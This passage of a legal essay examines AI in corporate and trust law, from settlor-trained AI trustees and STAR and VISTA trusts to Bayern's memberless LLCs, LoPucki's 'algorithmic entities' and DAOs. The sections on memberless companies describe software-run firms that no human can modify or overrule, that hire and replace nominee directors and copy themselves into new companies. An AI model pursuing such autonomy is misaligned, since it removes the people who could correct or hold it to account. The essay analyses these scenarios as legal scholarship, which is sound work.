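The law is more settled for a human director who uses AI as a tool. Bedell Cristin's *Care, diligence and skill* (2025) notes that the BVI, Cayman, Guernsey and Jersey had no legislation specific to AI, so directors' ordinary duties apply. The firm warns directors not to treat AI as a "black box" or use it on a "set and forget" basis. It advises them to test the system, investigate the supplier, and record what the AI recommended and why they accepted or rejected it. According to Carey Olsen, directors in the BVI may rely on expert advice only if they act in good faith and make proper inquiry.

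Regulators have taken the same approach. In January 2026 the Cayman Islands Monetary Authority published a review of outsourcing by regulated firms. An article on Mondaq reports that insufficient board oversight was one of the main weaknesses, and stresses that boards remain accountable for important functions they outsource. Stone and Shaw (2026) explain in *Corporate Governance 2026* that directors' general duties in Bermuda cover a decision to deploy AI like any other business decision. Bermuda's regulator proposed guidance for financial firms in August 2026. Walkers' *BMA consults on AI guidance for Bermuda financial services sector* (2026) reports that the guidance would match controls to the risk of each use of AI as well as the firm's size. Under that guidance, a small company that let a model send payments would need tighter controls than a large one that used it to draft letters.

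An Australian court discussed the issue in more detail in a 2026 case that the corporate regulator brought against former executives and directors of the casino company Star Entertainment. The directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting. Justice Michael Lee agreed that board papers had become "oppressive", according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors in *AI and board reporting*. He described directors who skim and assume someone would have highlighted anything alarming, which is close to what happened with PNC's last page. AI could help directors with the reading, but Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance* reports that it cannot replace their own informed judgement, because the statutory duty of care is personal and cannot be delegated. The law firm Ashurst adds that boards must use AI openly and under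 formal policies.

The non-executive directors nevertheless won. They were entitled to rely on the chief executive and general counsel to raise serious risks, but neither did, according to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*. In the Weavering case, Jones similarly accepted that the directors could have asked a named employee of PNC or of the manager to check the investment limits and relied on that person to do it honestly and competently. Directors can probably hand the same check to software if they choose it carefully and keep testing it, but they still have a duty to make sure the check happens and to respond to the results.

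Suppose a director asks a model to summarise PNC's report, and the summary omits the line about the counterparty. On Chadwick's reasoning she is probably in breach, because she relied on the report to monitor the manager and did not read its last page. Under a clause like 182 she would still owe nothing, because she suspected nothing. Her position would be weaker if the company's AI policy had warned her that summaries can leave out important details and she had relied on them anyway, because a liquidator could then argue that she did suspect something.

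## Proposals for an AI trustee

In the May 2025 issue of *Trusts & Estates*, two American lawyers, Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch, described an AI trustee that would keep making decisions as the settlor would have. They asked in the title whether a settlor could use AI to "stay in control forever". Their "settlor-trained AI", or STAI, would learn from the settlor's emails, texts, social media posts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. According to their firm, McGuireWoods, they concluded that a settlor could probably name such a program as a decision-maker alongside human oversight, but left open whether anyone should.

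Avi Kestenbaum and colleagues proposed a similar trustee in *The Virtual Clone Trustee* in 2012, before today's language models. According to Blum's *Alternatives to the Virtual Clone Trustee*, they would have gathered data from personality tests, including the Rorschach inkblot test, and from watching clients' daily behaviour. Blum preferred human trustees and offered ten tips for helping them succeed.

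*Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025), a podcast summary of the newer article, describes two cases in which courts had to work out what a dead settlor wanted. Beryl Buck left a fortune to the needy of one California county, and it grew so much that the trustees wanted to spend some of it elsewhere. Joseph Pulitzer told his family to keep his newspaper, *The World*, which later lost money. A trained model could have answered for Buck or Pulitzer, but its answer might not have been right for the trust. A New York court let Pulitzer's trustees sell the paper in 1931 because its losses threatened the income the trust existed to provide. A model trained on Pulitzer's devotion to the paper might well have recommended keeping it.

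### Who would own the property

To hold title to Henrik Dahl's house in Lisbon, a trustee must accept the transfer, appear on the land register, sign the contract when the house is sold, sue a tenant who stops paying, and pass the title to a successor. Only a legal person can do these things. Software can control a cryptocurrency wallet, but that does not make it the owner. Murphy accepts that current law seems to rule out an AI trustee. Most American states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, to serve as trustees.

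If Dahl transferred the house to a model anyway during his lifetime, the transfer would have no recipient, so he would probably still own the house and no trust would have begun. If he named the model in his will, his executors would take title to the estate first, and the trust could survive. Courts in the English tradition do not normally let a trust fail because it has no trustee. The trust document may give someone power to appoint one, and otherwise a court can appoint a trustee and transfer the property. Nolan's *Invoking the Administrative Jurisdiction* quotes Lord Eldon's statement in 1805 that if the trustee dies, "the court itself can execute the trust".

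Eldon added the condition that the court must be able to identify the property and the people or purposes it is for. If Dahl had left the model to work out who his beneficiaries were, a court might have been unable to carry out the trust. He would run a similar risk by insisting that only the model could be trustee, because a trust can fail if the trustee's identity is essential to it. If he did not insist on this, the court would appoint a human being or a trust company, and neither would have a general duty to follow the model.

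Murphy and Hirsch suggest a way round the problem. The trustee would be a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American type of company, whose operating agreement would require its human manager to follow the program's directions. Dahl hoped to have software direct Dahl Holdings through a similar company, Helm Ltd. Murphy regards the manager as a safeguard against the program's errors. That works only if the agreement lets the manager refuse the program's directions, but if the manager may refuse whenever a decision looks wrong, the manager is making the decisions instead of the program.

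### Three requests for the same money

Suppose Dahl's trust document lets the trustee, Anna Reis, pay capital to his daughter Maja, his son Emil or his sister Kirsten in whatever amounts she thinks fit. Dahl has died. Reis has €600,000 in cash, and a contract prevents her from selling any shares until next year. Each asks for the whole sum. Maja needs it to keep her hotel open. Emil, now an adult, is recovering from a gambling addiction and wants to buy a flat. Kirsten is ill and wants to move near a specialist clinic.

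Reis must first check that the document permits each payment. She then needs the hotel's accounts, some idea of how Emil is coping, and the cost of Kirsten's treatment after insurance. *In Defence of the Rule in Re Hastings-Bass* explains that trustees must consider what a responsible trustee would treat as relevant and ignore everything else. She must also be impartial, but she need not pay equal amounts. She could lend Maja part of the money, pay the clinic directly and cover Emil's rent for a year. She could also refuse all three. She may not promise Maja in advance that the hotel will always come first, because that would fetter her discretion by committing her before she knows the facts.

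A court would examine how Reis deliberated, not whether Reis had found the best answer. In *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor*, an English judgment about letters of wishes, Briggs (2008) quotes an 1851 ruling that judges examine the honesty, integrity and fairness of the trustees' deliberation and leave the conclusion alone except in particular cases. Trustees need not give reasons, but if they choose to give bad ones, a court can correct the decision. Because judges defer so much to the trustee's conclusion, it is very important that the trustee has actually deliberated.

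Now suppose the settlor-trained program decides. Dahl's emails show that he rescued the hotel twice, quarrelled with Kirsten over their mother's will, and thought addiction was a weakness. The program awards Maja everything. Dahl might have done the same, and he was free to be unfair with his own money, but a trustee must be fair. Briggs observed that settlors use confidential wish letters to record facts, concerns and occasionally prejudices about their families. A model trained on decades of private messages would pick up far more of those prejudices, and Reis would struggle to tell whether one of them had produced its answer.

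Dahl's views are still relevant, and Murphy suggests that the program could serve as a "living letter of wishes". Reis could ask it what Dahl would have thought and weigh the answer against Kirsten's diagnosis, which Dahl never knew about.

The position is different if Reis has to obey the program. In *Turner v Turner*, a 1984 English case, trustees had signed whatever the settlor put in front of them, and the judge held that their decisions had no effect because they had never exercised their discretion. Mondaq's *The Difficulties in Impeaching Trustees' Exercise of Discretionary Functions* draws a similar contrast between trustees who overlook something while making a decision and trustees who automatically do what the settlor tells them. If Reis obeyed the program without thinking, Maja might have to return the money.

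Murphy and Hirsch's operating agreement has this defect if the trust document gives the discretion to the company. Dahl could instead write the document so that payments follow a formula based on the program's answers, much as a settlor can make a payment depend on an exam result. Courts have not yet decided whether a model's output is certain enough for such a formula.

While he is alive, Dahl could also keep control by retraining the program whenever he dislikes an answer. Murphy warns that too much retained control could bring the fund back into the settlor's taxable estate or defeat its protection against creditors. Dahl could freeze the program when he creates the trust, but its information about the family would become more outdated each year. FFI Practitioner's *The Fifth Inheritance* adds that succession has always required one generation to stop making decisions so that the next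 could learn to make them.

Most of these objections concern imitating Dahl and would not apply to a program that Reis instructed to weigh the needs of Maja, Emil and Kirsten. In *A relationship of Logic and Life*, a practitioner writing for the business network pro-manchester doubts that any algorithm could handle late-night requests from a beneficiary with an addiction, because it would pursue equal treatment relentlessly. This objection fits a program with fixed rules better than a current language model, which can read Emil's messages and recommend paying his landlord instead of him.

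### Software as an adviser or delegate

Reyes (2024), in *Trust Law and AI*, expects that AI could be an acceptable trustee and rejects the view that discretionary trusts are unsuited to it. According to *AI and trusteeship* by Lloyd Brown, a law lecturer at Swansea University, Reyes would have human "protectors" assist the AI and would deal with programming errors through contractual remedies. Brown disagrees with Reyes, arguing that AI would still lack legal personality and that neither measure relieves trustees of their own accountability.

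Brown also goes through a trustee's duties one by one and argues that they need human judgement. In one of his cases, an heir entitled to 46 of 80 parts of a shareholding in a hotel company asked for his shares. The court had the shares sold on the open market instead, because his portion would have given him control of the company and so been worth more than his fraction of the total. Brown considers such reasoning beyond current AI, but he tests no system, and current models can explain why a controlling stake is worth more. His argument about accountability is stronger because better models do not weaken it.

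In England, the Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees appoint agents to manage investments, but not to decide which beneficiary gets the money. In *Artificial intelligence & Trusts and Trustees*, Brown argues that the law assumes these agents are legal persons, so a trustee who uses software has not delegated anything to it. Brown explains that trustees are not liable for an agent's default if they took proper care in appointing the agent and reviewing the arrangement. A trustee could rely on that rule if she hired an investment firm whose AI lost money. If she ran the same model herself, a court would judge the investments as her own decisions. Brown adds that a model's recommendation would not count as the "advice" that trustees must obtain under the Act, because the adviser needs a licence.

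Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, reads American law more generously. Most states have adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, which lets trustees delegate investment if they take care over three steps:

1. They select a suitable agent. For an AI system, this means checking its past performance, data and risk controls, and whether it favours its supplier's products.
2. They define what the agent may do, such as which assets it may buy and how much risk it may take.
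3. They review the agent's work periodically. With AI, this includes checking it again after an update.

The Act does not define "agent", and Palkowski found no statute that categorically excludes AI. He concludes that AI can probably qualify as an agent if the trustee keeps meaningful oversight, although it is harder to prove that the trustee chose a system carefully when nobody can explain how it works.

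Palkowski cites a Pennsylvania decision holding that a fiduciary who follows these steps is not responsible for the agent's investment decisions. The Act balances that protection by imposing a duty of reasonable care on the agent, but software cannot owe a duty or pay damages. If a court accepted software as the agent and the investments failed, a trustee who followed the steps would not be liable for the losses, and the beneficiaries would have no agent to sue.

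If the software's supplier were treated as the agent, there would at least be someone to sue. The trustee might have to bring the claim, though, because in a case Ogier reports, a Jersey court held that a trustee's agent generally owes the beneficiaries no duty of care. Tracz (2026) argues in *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule* that trustees who hire human advisers also need to know whether those advisers use AI, because financial data is limited and noisy and markets keep changing.

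### Directed trusts and private trust companies

In a directed trust, the trustee holds title while someone else, often called a trust director, makes some of the decisions. O'Brien, in *Law Firms as Trust Directors*, sees directed trusts as part of a trend towards giving settlors more control. Offshore trusts often have a protector, who may veto or direct some of the trustee's decisions. Nolan explains that this appeals to a settlor who does not know the offshore trustee well, because a trusted friend can hold these powers instead of the settlor.

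Murphy suggests that the trained program could be the director or protector. But the Uniform Directed Trust Act, a 2017 model law that many states have adopted, defines a trust director as a person. Dahl would need a company to hold that office too, with the program making its decisions. This would still improve on the LLC trustee, because Reis would keep title to the property as a separate trustee. The Act gives the director the same duties as a trustee with similar powers, and forbids the trustee to follow a direction if that would be wilful misconduct. Reis could therefore refuse to send the fund to a thief, but she would not have to stop a merely foolish investment.

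A private trust company acts as trustee for the trusts of one family or a connected group. NAEPC, an American association of estate planners, says one of the main benefits is that relatives can take part in investment decisions. Some private trust companies hold licences, but the BVI and the Cayman Islands exempt them from full licensing if they serve only connected trusts and use a licensed local firm as registered agent or registered office.

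Dahl could form a private trust company and put Helm on its board. The software would then make the trustee's decisions, and the company would hold title to the trust property. This is as close as existing law comes to an AI trustee. Maja could sue the company, but it may have almost no money of its own. The licensed local firm could also refuse to act for a trustee with no human responsible for it.

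### STAR and VISTA trusts

If Dahl owned the private trust company, he would control the trustee. Offshore lawyers often avoid this by putting the company's shares into a trust for a purpose, such as "owning the trustee of the Dahl family trusts". English law rejects most non-charitable purpose trusts because they have no beneficiary who could go to court. Crawford (2026) argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that the real purpose of this rule was to ensure that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. Many legislatures now allow purpose trusts, such as trusts for the care of animals, and Crawford thinks a trust to maintain an AI companion forever would most likely be valid too. Because purpose trusts have no beneficiary, someone else has to enforce them.

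Cayman's solution is the STAR trust, named after the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law of 1997. A STAR trust can benefit people, serve purposes, or both. Being a beneficiary does not in itself give someone the right to sue the trustee. Only an "enforcer" appointed by the trust document or a court has that right. The trustee must be, or include, a licensed trust company or a registered private trust company, so Dahl could not appoint a model as sole trustee.

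A private trust company that followed the program's decisions could still be the trustee. If the program refused Kirsten's request for bad reasons, she would have to persuade the enforcer to act. A vigilant enforcer with access to the program's records might protect her better than an ordinary right to sue, because trustees can usually keep their reasons private. But Dahl might have chosen as enforcer an elderly friend who never checked the records, or a company run by the same program, in which case the program would be reviewing its own decisions.

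The BVI's VISTA trust, created by the Virgin Islands Special Trusts Act 2003, is for settlors who want a trust to hold a company without the trustee interfering in it. A prudent trustee would normally watch over a company it controls, and might sell a risky one. Under a VISTA trust, the trustee keeps the shares in a BVI company and leaves the business to the directors. The trust document can set rules for whom the trustee must appoint to the board. Beneficiaries can still enforce the trust. They and certain other people may also make an "intervention call" that requires the trustee to step in, but only for reasons the document allows.

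This leaves software much more room than a STAR trust does. Suppose a VISTA trust holds Dahl Holdings as a BVI company, and Dahl's rules tell the trustee to keep Helm as the company's only director. Helm could manage the whole €40 million, and the trustee would have no duty to supervise it. If Dahl had listed heavy losses as a ground for intervention, Maja could make the trustee act. Otherwise, the claim for bad management would belong to Dahl Holdings, and Helm would decide whether the company sued Helm. A settlor who wanted the software to act without interference would have little reason to list heavy losses, even though that is when his family would most need the trustee to be able to intervene.

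### What a trustee must always owe

English law limits how far a trust document can excuse a trustee from liability. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Armitage v. Nurse* (1997). Trustees held farmland and money for Paula Armitage under a clause that made them liable only for losses caused by their own actual fraud. Her lawyers argued that the clause contradicted the idea of a trust.

Lord Justice Millett agreed that there is an "irreducible core" of obligations, because there is no trust unless beneficiaries have rights they can enforce. But he limited the core to performing the trust honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries' benefit. It does not include skill, care, prudence or diligence, so the clause was valid. Under a similar clause, Dahl's private trust company could carelessly let a bad model ruin the fund and owe Maja nothing.

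Two limits would remain. Millett said that a trustee who relies on such a clause to justify a planned action is reckless and loses its protection. A trust company that installed an untested model because the clause would cover any losses could lose protection this way. The core also requires good faith towards the beneficiaries, and a program built to please Dahl has a different aim. A trustee who pays out knowing that the program is punishing Kirsten for an old quarrel would have trouble claiming to act for her benefit. That knowledge would be harder to prove if nobody had read the program's reasoning.

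Drafters can also weaken a trustee's duties without excluding them. According to *The Irreducible Cores of Trustee Obligations*, they sometimes subject the trustee to the directions of a protector who owes no fiduciary duties, and many common law jurisdictions accept much of this practice.

### The "fiduciary vacuum"

Erskine (2026) argues in *The Fiduciary Vacuum* that American states have loosened trustees' duties to attract trust business just as trustees are starting to use AI. Tennessee has removed good faith from its list of mandatory duties. Delaware lets a trust document excuse a trustee for anything short of "wilful misconduct", which it defines narrowly. Forty-seven states authorise directed trusts, and some allow "silent" trusts, whose beneficiaries may not know that the trust exists. A 2025 UBS survey of 317 family offices, the private firms that manage rich families' wealth,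 found that more than 80 per cent expected to invest in AI within two to three years.

Erskine, an estate lawyer, imagines a silent trust whose director uses AI to move investments without reviewing each decision, and the AI causes a large loss. The director owes no fiduciary duties, the trust document excuses the trustee for following the director, the AI is not a legal person, and the beneficiaries do not know there is anything to complain about, so Erskine concludes that nobody is responsible. An earlier version of Erskine's article calls the "human in the loop" a legal fiction when software adjusts a portfolio too fast for anyone to review the changes.

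The scenario is hypothetical, and Erskine cites no trust in which it has happened. Delaware is not unusual in tolerating careless trustees, since *Armitage v Nurse* also lets a trust document excuse gross negligence. The secrecy is more troubling. Millett said in *Armitage* that every beneficiary is entitled to see the trust accounts, so Maja could at least find out that money was missing, but beneficiaries of a silent trust may never learn enough to enforce even the duties that a trust document cannot remove.

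The Uniform Directed Trust Act partly addresses Erskine's concern, because a director who has a trustee's duties cannot escape liability just by using software. But Delaware and South Dakota, two of the states he is concerned about, have their own rules. Palkowski's three steps also protect beneficiaries less than they seem to, because a settlor can override the prudent investor rule in the trust document.

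Marks proposes a broader solution, under which whoever deploys an AI system would owe fiduciary duties within the scope of what the system undertook to do, and could not disclaim them in standard terms of service. The trust director in Erskine's scenario might then be liable. But a court would have to stretch the idea, because Marks is concerned with people who use an AI system and come to trust it, and Erskine's beneficiaries have never heard of the system. The settlor also removed the duties deliberately, in the trust document.

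Erskine advises families with a silent trust to ask whether the beneficiaries, or at least a representative with real fiduciary duties, can find out how the trustee uses AI. For Dahl's trust, the representative could be a lawyer independent of Reis who receives the accounts, knows which program chooses the investments, and has the right to sue.

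## Companies without human members: Shawn Bayern's proposal

Unlike Helm Ltd, the BVI company through which Henrik Dahl hoped to let software run Dahl Holdings, an LLC does not need a director. Murphy and Hirsch chose this American type of company for their AI trustee. Its owners, known as members, can run it under an operating agreement they write themselves. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that an LLC can do without members too, which would leave software in charge of a company with no human owners or directors.

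Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, began with Bitcoin, which lets a program receive and spend money without a bank account. One of his examples was a program that runs a network of vending machines. It could pay people to install and refill them, and might undercut its rivals because it did not need to make a profit. The program could not own a machine or sue a customer, but an LLC that always followed its decisions could do both.

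### The zero-member company

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern describes the method in four steps. Suppose Dahl uses it to replace Helm Ltd with an American company, Helm LLC.

1. Dahl files the formation papers with a state and becomes Helm's only member.
2. He has Helm adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides, within any limits he writes in.
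3. He transfers to Helm the computers that run the program and any intellectual property rights over it.
4. He withdraws, which leaves Helm with no members.

The operating agreement gives the program's decisions legal effect without making the program a legal person, much as a loan contract can make the interest depend on a published rate. Because BVI law accepts corporate directors, Helm could probably be the sole director of Dahl Holdings, and the chain of directors would end there. Dahl could then no longer overrule the program, even if it made bad decisions.

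The first and third steps are routine. The second raises a question about certainty, because a court may refuse to enforce an agreement that is too vague. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that a drafter can be as precise as necessary. There is also a practical difficulty, because if someone sues Helm and nobody responds, the court can enter judgment against it. In 2014 Bayern thought software probably couldn't work out what to do about a lawsuit, and he later suggested keeping a lawyer on retainer. Current language models can read a claim and instruct a lawyer, which reduces this difficulty.

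### When the last member leaves

The dispute is mostly about the fourth step. Several American states base their LLC law on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute under which a company by default dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. This allows for ordinary gaps in membership. For example, a family's LLC might have no members after the second parent dies, while the children have thirty days to decide whether to join.

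Bayern noticed that the model statute lists the rules an operating agreement cannot change, and that the 90-day rule is not on the list. Dahl could therefore write an agreement that extends the period forever. In 2014 Bayern conceded that the omission might be an oversight. Five years later he had better evidence in the official comment on the 2013 version, which explains that all the grounds for dissolution in that section are defaults, except dissolution by a court or by the state's administrators.

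Other statutes are similar. New York's gives an LLC that has lost its last member 180 days, or whatever other period its operating agreement provides, to find a new one. Virginia's expressly allows an LLC to start without members and sets no default time limit for replacing the last one to leave. Legislators had more modest uses in mind, such as "shelf" companies that a formation agent registers in advance and sells later. But the wording leaves Bayern's reading open, especially in Virginia.

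If a court enforced the 90-day rule anyway, Helm would be dissolved and enter a winding-up period. During that period, a company collects what it is owed, sells its assets and pays its debts, and it can still sue and be sued. Bayern points out that winding up can take years, and that people who are not members can carry it out under contracts that bind them to the program's decisions. This would be of limited use to Dahl, because he wants software to look after his family's money for decades, and a company in winding up is supposed to be closing its business.

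### Two companies that own each other

A variant avoids the 90-day rule. Dahl forms two companies, Helm LLC and Tiller LLC, and gives both an operating agreement that follows the program. He has each company admit the other as a member, then withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, so the 90-day period never starts.

Cross-ownership depends on two features of LLC law. One company can be a member of another, which has been common for decades, and LLC statutes typically lack corporate law's restriction on circular holdings. In Delaware, for example, a corporation's subsidiary cannot vote the shares it holds in its parent, because directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. Even if a state extended that restriction to LLCs, neither Helm nor Tiller would need to vote, since their operating agreements already specify who makes decisions.

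The best evidence for the version with a pair of LLCs is that an opponent, the UCLA law professor LoPucki, accepts that it would work, despite finding Bayern's reading of the 90-day rule questionable (*Algorithmic Entities*, 2018). LoPucki uses "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity whose decisions an algorithm makes without human participation, and whose creator can no longer modify the algorithm.

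LoPucki also found a way around Delaware's rule that every director of a corporation must be human. The statute lets a corporation's founding certificate provide for management without a board. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provides for management by BA 230 LLC instead of a board. Delaware accepted the filing, and in August 2017 its website still listed the corporation in good standing. A judge might still read the statute differently.

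Software could also run a company that has many human members, if those members are powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join an LLC whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, and paying 20 of them extra to vote no. A single friendly member would be less reliable, since that person could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money.

### Would a court refuse?

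Matthew Scherer, a writer on AI and law, argued that courts would not accept a company without members. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer thought Helm would stop being an LLC when Dahl left. Bayern has the stronger argument from the text. He answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute provides for LLCs that continue without members.

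Scherer objects more broadly that the result is absurd and that no legislature intended it. Bayern responds by asking how the question would reach a judge. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and sue. He asks what they have lost, and whether the court should return the house to a seller who has already received the full price. He adds that single-owner companies, which lawyers once regarded as an abuse, are now common.

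Nobody is harmed in the house example. Suppose instead that Helm, as director of Dahl Holdings, sells the family's shares for half their value, and Dahl's son Emil can no longer pay his rent. A judge would then have a reason to look for somebody responsible. The judge might not need to decide whether a memberless company is valid, because Dahl may be liable himself. Bayern accepts that an LLC protects its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own wrongs, and that the designer of an unreasonably dangerous system could be liable for negligence. If Dahl is dead, Emil would have to claim against his estate.

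Helm also lacks the human members who would usually complain. Under the model statute, members can ask a court to dissolve an LLC for fraud or oppression, but Helm has no members or, in the cross-owned version, only Tiller, which follows the same program. Creditors and other outsiders could still sue Helm, and the state could still dissolve it, but neither would be monitoring whether Helm treated Emil fairly.

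Neither Bayern in 2019 nor LoPucki in 2018 cites a court decision on a company that software controls and no human being owns, so the argument over the fourth step remains a prediction about what judges would do. Courts may also have few chances to test it. LLCs do not have to file their operating agreements with the state, so outsiders would rarely learn that a company had no members, and a founder could falsely name one. This makes the practice hard to detect, as many kinds of fraud are, but it does not prove Bayern's claim that nobody could stop it.

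### England, Germany and Switzerland

Other countries are less accommodating. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, examines English, German and Swiss law as of 2017.

In England, the rule that every company must have a human director prevents software from running a company alone. A limited liability partnership (LLP) is more promising, because it has no board and its two required members can both be companies. Those members could agree that the LLP will adopt the program's decisions, though they would still have to approve its accounts. If both members withdrew simultaneously, no rule would automatically end the LLP, but a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off for failing to file accounts. Bayern and colleagues therefore consider the version that keeps two members more likely to succeed. They knew of no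 litigation over either version.

German lawyers have debated the "no-man company" since 1915. A GmbH, the standard German private company, can lose its last member by accident, for example if its only owner dies and leaves the shares to the company. Most scholars think such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of their main reasons is that nobody would be left to make decisions, an argument that software weakens. But even a GmbH without members must have a human director.

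Swiss law prevents a company from owning all its own shares, directly or through a subsidiary, and requires a human director. A Swiss foundation has no members, but it must have a purpose that benefits someone and a board of human beings, normally at least three. A public authority supervises it permanently. Dahl could therefore have a foundation that uses software, but not one that software runs alone.

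LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions and chose the company type most open to control by software in each. All eight required at least one member, so Bayern's zero-member company would fail in all of them. The members could be companies, however, and the other rules varied widely.

| Type of company, most open to software first | Ban on circular ownership | Human beings required |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | None |
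| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | Weak | None |
| British company | Yes | One director |
| Chinese limited liability company | None | One director and one supervisor |
| German GmbH | None | One director |
| Japanese LLC | None | One representative |
| Indian LLP | None | Two designated partners |
| Swiss LLC | Yes | One managing director |

A Cayman LLC would suit Dahl best, since Helm and Tiller could own each other there without any human director. In most of the other places, requiring a human director may do little to restrain the software. LoPucki notes that nominee directors are typically bound by contract to follow instructions and resign on request. A program that controls a company's shares could hire a nominee and replace anyone who refused an order.

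### How far the company can travel

Germany's rules on directors would matter less to Dahl if he could form Helm in America and have it operate in Germany. Whether he can depends on how far other countries follow the internal affairs rule, under which the law of the place where a company is formed governs its inner workings. The usual justification is that a company could otherwise face conflicting demands from every place where it does business. American courts apply the rule firmly, so Bayern's proposal needs only one state that allows companies without members. If Virginia accepts a memberless Helm, an Ohio court would ordinarily accept it too.

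LoPucki argues that the rule covers far more than relations inside a company. The law of the place of formation also determines who may create the company, what they must disclose, and whether a human must take part in running it. In many European countries it also governs veil piercing, in which a court makes a company's owner pay its debts. A company like Helm would have no human owner for a court to hold liable.

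The rule is weaker outside the United States. Some European countries have traditionally applied the "real seat" doctrine, which requires a business to incorporate where it has its headquarters. A company headquartered in one of these countries but incorporated elsewhere may lose its legal status there. The European Court of Justice limited the doctrine in the *Centros* case of 1999, when it held that Denmark could not refuse to register the branch of a British company that did all its business in Denmark. That protection covers companies from the European Economic Area or from countries with a suitable treaty. LoPucki thinks a 1954 treaty probably gives Delaware companies similar rights in Germany. If a company run by a program on rented servers had no such protection, courts would have to decide where its headquarters is, and the doctrine offers no obvious answer.

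Japan restricts foreign companies that have their head office there, and India applies its own Companies Act to foreign companies that are at least half Indian-owned. Courts in most countries can also refuse to give effect to anything that offends basic public policy. Bayern and colleagues suggest that a court might use this power against particular conduct by a software-controlled company, even if it accepts that the company exists.

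The internal affairs rule would help Helm keep its unusual management, but it does not exempt a company from ordinary local law. If Helm bought Dahl's house in Lisbon, Portugal could still tax the house, and a Portuguese court could order its sale to pay a debt.

### LoPucki's warning

Bayern saw few drawbacks in allowing these companies, because a program with the help of one willing person or company can already do almost everything they would make possible. LoPucki disagrees for two main reasons.

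One advantage of a company for a program is access to the legitimate economy. A program that steals cryptocurrency can keep it, but it cannot rent an office, open a bank account or sue a debtor. Using a false human identity would require fraud, which someone might expose. A company gives the program a lawful identity, and businesses are used to dealing with companies whose employees and lawyers change.

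The other is the loss of the human collaborator. Even an unscrupulous person usually has limits, and may fear prison or the disapproval of friends. A program has none of these restraints unless someone builds them in. LoPucki also worries about how easily a program could copy itself into new companies. This risk is discussed in a later section on AI-run companies that multiply across borders. He concludes that algorithmic entities would prosper first in crime and terrorism.

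The argument about deterrence is more convincing, since nobody inside the company would have to fear a judgment like the one in the Weavering case. The prediction about crime is weaker because LoPucki supports it by reasoning about comparative advantage, not with cases. A criminal who creates a company that no human can control also gives up a good deal, including the ability to take the profits at any time. Many criminals would presumably prefer an ordinary shell company with a nominee.

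But some founders would have reasons to give up control. LoPucki lists curiosity, supporting a cause after death, and avoiding liability. If Dahl told the program only to maximise returns and it later committed fraud, prosecutors might be unable to prove that he intended the fraud. LoPucki also foresees people using such companies to manipulate their descendants in ways that inheritance law forbids. A settlor who wants to "stay in control forever" might try something similar.

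How ruthless the program would be depends on its training. Developers now train language models to refuse many harmful requests, so a company running on one might behave better than LoPucki feared. Such training is little protection against a founder who looks for a model that does not refuse, or who retrains one.

### Competition for registrations

In 2015 Bayern wrote that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked his idea. LoPucki considers this naive, because governments compete to register companies. In the mid-2000s, fees and taxes from companies brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A state that banned algorithmic entities would lose customers to states that allowed them, and a company registered elsewhere could still operate in the state with the ban.

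An existing company could leave as well. Without moving its business, it could merge into a new company elsewhere, sell its assets to one, or in some places convert directly into a foreign company. Six of LoPucki's eight jurisdictions, all except China and Japan, offered at least one of these routes for both entering and leaving. Delaware lets a foreign company register there while still existing at home, so it can leave quickly if its home government turns hostile. Companies could also campaign against a ban. The US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision allows corporations to spend money on elections, though a court might decide that a company with no people behind it has no such right.

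LoPucki's own survey gives this theory mixed support. Three of the eight jurisdictions sell companies mainly to foreigners. Two of them, the Cayman Islands and Ras Al Khaimah, were the most open to software, but the third, Switzerland, was the least open, so competition for registrations evidently does not force every seller to drop its rules. But a ban fails if even one convenient jurisdiction does not adopt it, and Delaware's draft law on companies managed by AI suggests that some legislators see a market for them.

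The weaker part of LoPucki's case is the assumption that company law must solve the problem by itself. LoPucki acknowledges that governments could regulate the algorithms directly but sets that possibility aside. Governments could also require every company that does business in their territory, wherever it was formed, to name a human being who controls it. In 2018 they generally deferred to the place of formation instead, although American states already required companies from elsewhere to register before doing business. Portugal could not stop Virginia from registering Helm, but it could refuse to record Helm as the owner of the Lisbon house until a human being accepted responsibility for it.

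## DAOs in court and in statute

Bayern's memberless company still begins with a filing at a state registry, but many groups that call themselves decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) have never filed anything. They manage common funds through votes and programs on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions that no single party controls. When an unregistered DAO breaks the law or loses someone's money, a court has to work out whom it can hold responsible.

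### How a DAO decides and pays

Suppose Maja Dahl and 300 other hotel owners want a common emergency fund. Each pays cryptocurrency into a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the money and releases it only on the conditions in its code. In return, each receives digital tokens that carry votes in proportion to the amount paid in. After a storm, a hotel owner in Faro asks for 20,000 dollars on the group's online forum. The members discuss the request and hold a non-binding poll called a "snapshot vote". The poll shows support, so a member puts the request to a binding vote on the blockchain. Members with enough tokens vote yes, and the contract sends the money without a treasurer's signature. No single member can stop the payment.

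Although "autonomous" is in the name, the members make the decision here and the software only carries it out. A group could go further and let an AI agent cast the votes or a program decide which claims to pay.

### The regulator and the chat box

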